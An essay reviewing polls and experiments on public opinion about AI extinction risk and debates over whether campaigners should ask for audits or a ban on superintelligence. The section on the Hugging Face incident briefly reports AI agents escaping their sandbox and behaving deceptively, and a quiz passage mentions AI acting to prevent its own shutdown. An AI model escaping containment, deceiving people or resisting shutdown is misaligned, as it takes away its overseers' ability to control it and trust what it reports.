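Academic researchers have observed the same difference between formats under more controlled conditions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 respondents in seven countries, including the United States and China. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both on a seven-point scale.

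When people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had to choose between proposals, they picked those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but that gap was only about a quarter as large. When they rated proposals separately, they gave even the less popular features average scores above the midpoint. Self-regulation might well look popular in a stand-alone poll, even though American respondents preferred government authority when they had to choose. The experiment did not include a ban, so it helps explain how question format affects support but doesn't measure support for a ban.

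Pollsters can also test how firm an opinion is by showing people the arguments against it first. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey about lethal autonomous weapons, between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty banning them convincing, while 74% to 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. After reading both, 74% wanted the United States to work towards the treaty and an international agency to enforce it. So a proposed ban on a type of AI can keep a large majority after people have read the objections. This may not hold for superintelligence, which is much harder to picture than these weapons and which some people expect to cure diseases.

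### Has belief in extinction risk grown?

Many Americans now say that AI could kill everyone. In Politico's September poll, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, while 22% thought it very small or absent. Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll (73%) than saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's (63%), but people can be concerned about a risk they consider small, so the difference doesn't show that belief grew during September.

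These answers also don't show that most Americans share the estimates of researchers such as Hubinger, because "moderate" may mean 1% to one person and 40% to another. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares's extinction argument is mainly about autonomous AI, and a ban on superintelligence would do less about misuse of weaker systems.

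To measure a change, a pollster has to repeat a question. The table lists some repeated questions about AI in general.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026, then 53% in September 2026 |
| Quinnipiac: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% in April 2025 | 74% in March 2026 |
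| AI Policy Institute: more concerned than excited about AI | 50% in January 2025 | 56% in June 2026 |

Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the 11-point rise in expected harm. The figures on regulation are from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) trend tables, and the earlier figure for concern is from Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. In the same 17 months, the share who were excited about AI fell from 25% to 18%. Americans were therefore becoming more worried well before Coxon resigned.

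Only the question about daily life has results from after the resignation, and they were almost the same as before. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, gives a different impression. Both findings could be right, because a warning about extinction may make people take the risks of AI more seriously without changing what they expect from it at work or at school.

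Views on the speed of development also look stable, though the comparison relies on two different pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, and an AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The autumn's events may have increased news coverage of the subject more than they changed how many people are worried.

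### Sponsors, agreement and knowledge

Several of these pollsters or their sponsors want a particular policy. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its poll showed strong support for one. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* (2026) that it educates the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and mandatory oversight won in its survey. Their results could still be accurate. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and says the results were close. Quinnipiac, which has no comparable stake, found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed.

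Sponsors have more influence over the choice of questions and the description of the results. In its report, the AI Policy Institute calls the option that lost to guardrails an "outright ban", although the wording made it temporary and conditional. The institute also says that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached, but the published wording of the three main choices contains no argument against guardrails, such as the cost or the risk of falling behind China. Support was lower on questions that did include objections, such as those on government safety testing (59%) and shared international standards (55%). Those are different policies, so the objections may not explain the lower figures, but the 78% support for guardrails over no regulation would probably fall if voters heard the case against guardrails.

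Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, could inflate the 82% who agreed that companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI, and the 86% who wanted an "off switch" for the most powerful systems. But it can't easily explain such large majorities. If people who thought about the question were evenly split, about 64% of all respondents would have had to agree automatically to produce the 82% figure. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), on the AP-NORC poll, also reports that eight in ten Americans want to keep AI under human control. Acquiescence is less of a problem in forced choices, because neither option amounts to agreeing with the pollster.

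Limited knowledge may make opinions easier to change. The Future of Life Institute's poll included a quiz about what AI can already do. Among the 15% of adults with the lowest scores, heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular approaches, yet 39% supported unrestricted development, a much larger share than in most other groups. Some of them probably supported conflicting proposals. People with high scores were more worried, with 79% considering possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores.

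The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe those things are likely to worry more about AI, so the quiz partly measured concern as well as knowledge. Its results therefore don't establish that learning about AI makes people favour a ban. Among respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high 46% supported unrestricted development.

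### From agreement to votes

Even firm support may have little effect on an election if voters care more about other things. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without basing their own vote on AI. The parties also differ in how strongly their voters feel. The institute found only a one-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI. But YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A Republican legislator who saw only the one-point gap would probably overestimate the pressure from Republican voters.

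Voters who do care may not know whom to support. The AP-NORC poll found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that leading Democrats were avoiding the issue of a pause on AI, which the progressive pollster Adam Carlson called "a big strategic error". Candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterm elections were quicker to embrace a pause on data centres. Data centres are a local issue with visible drawbacks, and voters had already turned against many of the projects.

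William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August, partly by appealing to fears about data centres. In September he called for a pause on both data-centre construction and the development of AI models. The voters who nominated him may also have supported a pause on models, but we can't infer from his win how many would have voted for that pause alone, because data centres were part of his appeal.

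## Experiments on messages about AI risk

A message from campaigners for stronger AI rules can make people more worried (concern), persuade them to favour a policy (support), or get them to act, for example by signing a petition (action). These outcomes don't always occur together. A film about rogue AI may frighten someone without giving her an opinion on audits, and someone else may sign a petition against a data centre because of his electricity bill.

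Some experiments on extinction warnings seem to contradict each other mainly because they measured different outcomes. In one study, extinction headlines made people more concerned about extinction. In another, people chose the messages most likely to make them act, and extinction came last of six themes.

### Extinction headlines and concern

People often complain that extinction warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

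Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about extinction, another about present harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups read about different subjects in similar prose.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect is modest, but reading five headlines takes only a minute or two. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall. The main sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. There was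 no such drop in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results are likely to arise by chance.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms could include everyone's death. Some participants may not have taken the statements about extinction literally.

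So campaigners can probably warn the public about extinction without making people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments don't rule out that extinction could displace other subjects in newspapers, which have limited space, or among legislators, who have limited time.

### Longer arguments

An hour of argument moved some people much further. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book with Yudkowsky. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from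 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' larger increase.

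The survey had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also unusually worried before the event, when 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. That left little room for an increase, though the share who agreed strongly did rise from 73% to 85%. The survey included no policy questions, so it's unclear whether attendees who became more alarmed wanted a ban or just more research.

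Short readings had little effect on AI experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning and gave each one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article. One reader dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

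Only 87 of the experts continued into the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to measure a shift of a quarter of a point, so Field could easily have missed an effect of that size. His result is good evidence that a few minutes' reading doesn't have a large effect, but it can't show that arguments never change experts' minds.

Evidence that concern leads to support is weaker. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of American and Dutch audiences, concluded that media coverage can raise awareness of extinction risk, and found that people whose awareness had risen widely endorsed a government role in regulating AI. However, those people may already have favoured regulation. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52%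 reported being moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56% reported being more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much their opinions have changed, and may report a change because they think the researcher wants one.

### Fear, hope and support for a pause

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford, measuring both concern and support. The study dates from 2023 or soon after, since she copied the wording of polls from that year. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control, but they differed mainly in tone. One dwelt only on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to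 reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share of its readers who rated the risk extremely low was a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates medicines. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary posted beneath the study nevertheless states that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation.

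When Johanna asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, the frightening article had the strongest effect. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely. This makes sense because someone who believes that regulators can make AI safe has reason to want a regulatory agency but less reason to want a pause. Campaigners for a pause may need to frighten people more than campaigners for ordinary regulation do.

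The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could have caused the result, such as readers finding the fearful one less credible. She randomly assigned which article people read but not which emotions they felt, and people who are easily frightened may differ in other ways that affect their view of a pause. She also warned that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

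### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and behaved deceptively. The incident gave campaigners a real example of AI getting out of control.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows its effect on ordinary listeners. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran these tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on two days in late July and two in August.

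The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full extent of the break-in became known before the August sessions, so Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and convinced participants that future dangers earlier groups had dismissed as fearmongering were plausible.

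Participants didn't need this persuasion to support rules. In July they favoured six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local control over data centres.

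Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

A campaigner who wants only such rules may not have to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. But the list did not include a ban or a pause, and people may well want more evidence of danger before they agree to those, as Johanna's result on the pause suggests.

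Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. It also changed more than one part of the script between July and August. The later version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the much higher-scoring claim that AI is dehumanising. The break-in probably explains much of the improvement, since participants reacted to it directly, but its exact contribution can't be determined.

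A story may not have to be true to have this effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compares several narratives, all but one of them from real news reports. The most compelling was the invented one, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. The break-in had no such victim, but listeners could at least picture the sequence of events. Telling an invented story is riskier for campaigners than describing a real incident, because an opponent can point out that nothing of the kind has happened.

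### Messages that people say would make them act

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

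Researchers can score such a test in several ways. The simplest formula for a message's score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times in this test. A message that people picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 700 times would score about +0.14. A score of zero means people picked the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

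Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues plot the scores on charts but do not discuss how many points separated existential risk from jobs and children.

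Even a large gap would not show that extinction messages fail, because the test ranked messages against each other, and a persuasive message can come last if the other 17 are better. The test had no control group and did not record whether anybody acted. The wording of a single message could also affect the result for a whole theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that the mental health average would have been zero without it. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible warnings about extinction.

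Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations for the result:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, so they push the message away.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid loss of control seems unrealistic.
- They engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The researchers did not test these explanations. They took them from older research on other subjects and acknowledge that they lack direct experimental evidence for AI. The explanation about death fits their results rather poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The explanation about personal experience fits the success of messages about jobs and children, but it also suggests that messages about mental health should have done better than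 they did. A proper test would change one feature at a time, for example by giving two groups the same extinction warning and adding a passage about the reader's own family for one of them.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise mobilising people around familiar harms and then directing their pressure towards broader rules. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory testing and independent audits, which could also help against catastrophic risks. The researchers admit that the effort might instead stop at age restrictions on chatbots. Those could be popular and worthwhile but do almost nothing about extinction. The researchers measured only the first step, so nobody knows how many people drawn in by a message about children would go on to support limits on frontier AI.

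### From willingness to signatures

Extinction also came last in a British trial completed in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, describes the randomised trial, in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and the lab measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The lab had earlier sought money for message experiments in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, where it described a "mobilization gap" between public worry about AI and participation in campaigns.

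The top score of exactly 100 suggests that each harm is scored relative to the strongest one, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act on it. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

The jobs theme did much better in the American test than in the British one. This may be because the American test did not include environmental harms, or because the two publics differ. Another possible reason comes from focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem to politics. By contrast, residents who oppose a data centre know which decision they want to stop and who will make it.

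According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Campaigners should be careful with this finding, because people already inclined to protest may also get angry more easily. Also according to the post, ControlAI used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. So a message that draws few signatures from the public may still work in meetings with legislators, who have more time to ask questions and whose job includes thinking about unfamiliar dangers.

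Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, compared what people said they would do with what they did. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the effects of AI and automation on the economy, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement promised policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers, and the balanced one promised both.

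In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced statement by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who had read an optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition for government action.

Nearly 43% of all respondents said they intended to sign one of three petitions matching the statements, but only about 3% signed on Change.org, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The effort of visiting another site presumably explains part of the drop. It may also help explain why the British trial collected so many more signatures, though the petitions were different too.

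Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. This is some evidence that a moderate request can do well when people have to act. But only about 340 people signed, they chose freely among the petitions, and the subject was economic policy. People who want both help for displaced workers and faster innovation might feel differently about a choice between audits and a ban.

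### Why the findings differ

An extinction message can have a larger effect than a message about jobs and still rank below it. In an invented example, a warning raises people's concern about extinction from 4 to 5 out of 10, while a message about jobs raises concern about jobs from 7 to 7.2. The extinction warning raised concern more, but people would still be more worried about jobs and might well call the jobs message more compelling. Hoes and Gilardi measured this kind of change, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured how messages ranked.

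Which result matters more depends on what a campaign needs. Most voters already favour safety rules, so a campaign for audits may gain more from getting existing supporters to act than from increasing support further. A message about children or a local data centre might prompt them to act if organisers can connect it to frontier AI. A campaign for a ban probably also has to raise concern, because many voters prefer guardrails when pollsters offer that option, and people who doubt the danger have little reason to choose the stricter policy.

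### Moderate and extreme requests

None of these studies randomly gave some people a message asking for audits and others a message asking for a ban, so none directly tests the claim that moderate messages win more support. The table shows what each study varied.

| Study | What varied | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | The danger described, or AI's benefits | Concern |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Nothing; everyone attended the same event | Concern |
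| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | The passage, including its danger and tone | Concern |
| Johanna | Tone | Concern, support and intention to learn more |
| Engagious | The script, but not at random | Reactions to messages and policies |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The danger described and the wording | Which messages people said would make them act |
| Social Change Lab's trial | The danger described | Willingness to act and signatures |
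| Battiston and colleagues | An economic forecast together with a policy promise | Support and signatures |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Features of the policy | Support |

Each statement that Battiston and colleagues tested combined a forecast with a promise, so if the pessimistic statement changed someone's mind, the cause could have been the forecast, the promise to protect workers or both. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the policy separately, but they measured which proposals people preferred without trying to persuade anyone, and they did not include a ban.

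### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could independently vary the danger a message describes and the policy it requests. Half the participants would read about extinction and half about a familiar harm, such as damage to children. Within each half, some would read a request for compulsory audits and others a request to ban superintelligence until developers can show it is safe. A separate control group would read nothing about AI.

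| | Request for audits | Request for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | Message A | Message B |
| Extinction | Message C | Message D |

Comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of asking for more, and comparing A and B with C and D would show the effect of describing a more extreme danger. The researchers could also see whether the effect of asking for more depends on the danger described. For example, a ban may seem excessive as a response to harmful chatbots but reasonable as a response to the risk of extinction. If so, campaigners who described the milder danger would weaken their own case for a ban.

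Each cell of the table should contain several messages by different writers, so that one badly written message can't decide the result. All the messages should be similar in length and cite equally trusted people. Half the participants could also read an opponent's reply about costs or China, since campaigners rarely speak unopposed.

Everyone would then answer the same questions about their concern and their support for each policy, and then have to choose between the two policies. Finally, they would get a link to a real petition making the request they had read. A second survey a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

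The petition would require a large sample because few people sign. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, researchers need roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people in each group, where p is the average share who sign and d is the difference they want to detect. If 3% signed after one request and 4% after the other, p would be 0.035 and d would be 0.01, so n would be about 5,400. The two requests together would need 10,800 people, as many as took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. Detecting a five-point difference in support, with about half of people in favour, would take only 1,600 people per request.

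The researchers would need some 43,000 people, about four times the full sample, to find out whether the danger described changed the request's effect on signatures by one percentage point. They could recruit fewer people if the petition were easier to sign, but a signature would then be weaker evidence of commitment.

The simpler version is affordable. Recruiting 10,800 people would cost roughly $45,000 to $90,000, before salaries, at the rates in Social Change Lab's proposal. The proposal budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for its British and American experiments, or about $4 to $8 each, depending on whether its figure of 1,600 people covered one country or both.

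## Whether calls for a ban help or hurt moderate proposals

Nobody has run such an experiment, so campaigners who fear extinction rely on their own experience when they argue about what to ask for. Some think everyone who privately favours a ban should say so in public. Others prefer modest requests, because they think these achieve more or because they expect talk of a ban to discredit the people who want audits.

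### What honesty requires

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), then colleagues at the AI company Conjecture, attacked a view they kept hearing from people in AI safety, that it is better to ask for something feasible and keep quiet about wanting to stop progress towards AI that matches people at most mental work. People who held this view thought stopping would be best, but they expected politicians to refuse and anyone who asked for it to lose credibility.

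Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also thought it was bad strategy, because if everyone who wants a stop keeps quiet, politicians conclude that hardly anyone wants one, and the few who say so look like extremists. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a developer's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. People who privately wanted AI progress to stop had praised these policies much more loudly than they had called for a stop, which let developers present a halt as a fringe idea.

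One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't pretend $15 is all she wants. Another asked whether most of the people under attack really believed AI progress should stop. Any of them who think audits are enough aren't hiding anything by asking for them.

A third reader gave a better example of understatement, Sam Altman's testimony at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would do significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

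Being honest therefore restricts campaigners less than Leahy and Alfour suggest. A campaigner can honestly make a moderate request by telling a legislator that she thinks only a ban would be enough, but that she is asking for audits because they could pass this year.

Honesty also rules out some tactics on the radical side. Critics of deliberate attempts to shift the Overton window object that such attempts use public statements to move opinion rather than to report what the speaker thinks. Someone who demands a permanent ban only to make audits look reasonable misleads people as much as someone who hides her support for a ban. Choosing a popular subject for tactical reasons raises the same problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused the campaign group ControlAI of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes in an earlier campaign, and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI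 down. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current strategy, denied that the campaign was misleading.

### Whether candour works

Nate Soares defends candour mainly because he thinks it works. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official their real worries. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

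Soares's other evidence was the response to his book with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for a comment, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would yet endorse it in public. The responses suggest that serious people will listen to a blunt warning. However, endorsing a book doesn't commit anyone to supporting a ban, and a politician risks nothing by praising it privately.

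Soares and a friend who helped to draft California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its veto. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had required a little less. Soares thought politicians had seen it as ordinary regulation of a promising industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. He also understates what the bill required, which was much more than annual reports.

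His suspicion about mismatched requests is still worth testing. A legislator who hears that AI may kill everyone, and is then asked for paperwork, may reasonably wonder whether the speaker believes the warning. A stronger request could remove that doubt, but so could a clear explanation of why the paperwork would help.

Candour may also encourage others who hold the same view to speak up. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, recalls trying in 2025 to start a "preference cascade" among safety researchers by getting them to take a public stance. Suppose 60 researchers out of 100 want AI development to stop, but each believes only ten do. All 60 may stay silent to avoid looking foolish. Once a few speak up, others learn they have company and find it easier to join in. But a cascade can only reveal opinions people already hold, so if most of the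 100 favour gradual research, honest statements will show that instead.

### The case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which works on safety measures that AI companies could adopt cheaply. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he argues that this kind of work keeps a person's thinking accurate. He spends his time trying to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI and will notice a weak argument. Campaigners for radical change, he says, mostly address legislators and the public, who know less, so they get more practice at attracting attention than at being right. He can also see whether a company does the specific thing he asked for, while a radical may have trouble telling real allies from people who only sound sympathetic.

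Shlegeris agrees that working with AI companies can make moderates too friendly towards them. He says none of this is a strong reason to think moderates have the better strategy. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects and attributes part of the difference to specialisation.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates had made serious mistakes because they wanted to sound reasonable. He cited a forecast from around 2021 of human-level AI in about 2050, and a report's 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Other readers pointed out that he had misdescribed part of the report, and he accepted the correction. His broader complaint may still be right, since a group that rewards people for sounding sensible will tend to discount alarming conclusions even when they are true.

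But as another reader observed, a person can hold extreme beliefs and use moderate methods. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% might still work on a cheap monitor because she thinks she can persuade a company to install it. Yudkowsky was criticising moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris was mostly defending moderate work, so both could be right. Their exchange doesn't settle whether campaigning for a ban makes it harder for Shlegeris to get his monitor installed.

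### ControlAI's briefings of legislators

ControlAI has tried speaking candidly to legislators more extensively than anyone else. Its staff email them to ask for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence and invite them to sign a public statement. Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that experts had warned the group against talking to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

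The fullest account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on the draft, which is reason to treat its praise cautiously. It reports 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff briefed the politicians, starting with no parliamentary contacts. Of the politicians they met who did not already support the cause, about 48.5% signed.

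The table shows the campaign's reach by country.

| Country | What the statement asks for | Lawmakers briefed | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 |
| Canada | An international prohibition on superintelligence | More than 135 by November 2026 | More than 40 |
| Germany | An international prohibition on superintelligence | No figure | 1 listed |
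| United States | No figure for a statement | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months | No figure |

In Britain, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it asks the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) noted that Labour made that promise in its election manifesto. The signatures show that an extreme warning can win support for a moderate request, but not that lawmakers want a ban.

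Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Fortune that success would mean the government formally recognising superintelligence as a threat and putting guardrails in place (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She also wants serious investment in Britain's own AI, which is compatible with a ban on superintelligence but would be an odd demand from someone who wanted to stop AI altogether.

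The Canadian statement is a closer test of an extreme request. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* quotes its call for a "trust but verify" regime, under which countries would prohibit superintelligence and check each other's compliance. Ishual, who runs the Canadian campaign alone, has given more than 200 briefings. Assuming every Canadian supporter was briefed, about 30% of those briefed signed, compared with nearly half in Britain. The stricter request may explain the gap, but the Canadian statement has been public only since June, and the two parliaments differ in many other ways.

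On September 8, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a stricter proposal in Britain, a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that it would also restrict precursors, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The 93 Westminster politicians who had signed the milder statement by May may not be the same people, but the numbers suggest that asking for a ban did not drive away most of the support.

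### From signatures to law

None of this has yet produced a law. Sobel's bill was scheduled for second reading on November 13, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs very rarely pass without government support.

The campaign has put the subject on Parliament's agenda, and the House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In the first debate, Lord Fairfax asked the government to protect humanity from extinction and feared there might be only five years to do so (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the second, a supporter of action stressed that they were "no Luddite" and praised what AI could do for the economy (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

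In March, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, and ControlAI advised on the text. This is a moderate measure from a campaign that also wants a ban, so the same people can make both radical and moderate proposals. The power could help if officials noticed a dangerous system in time, but it would not stop a company in another country.

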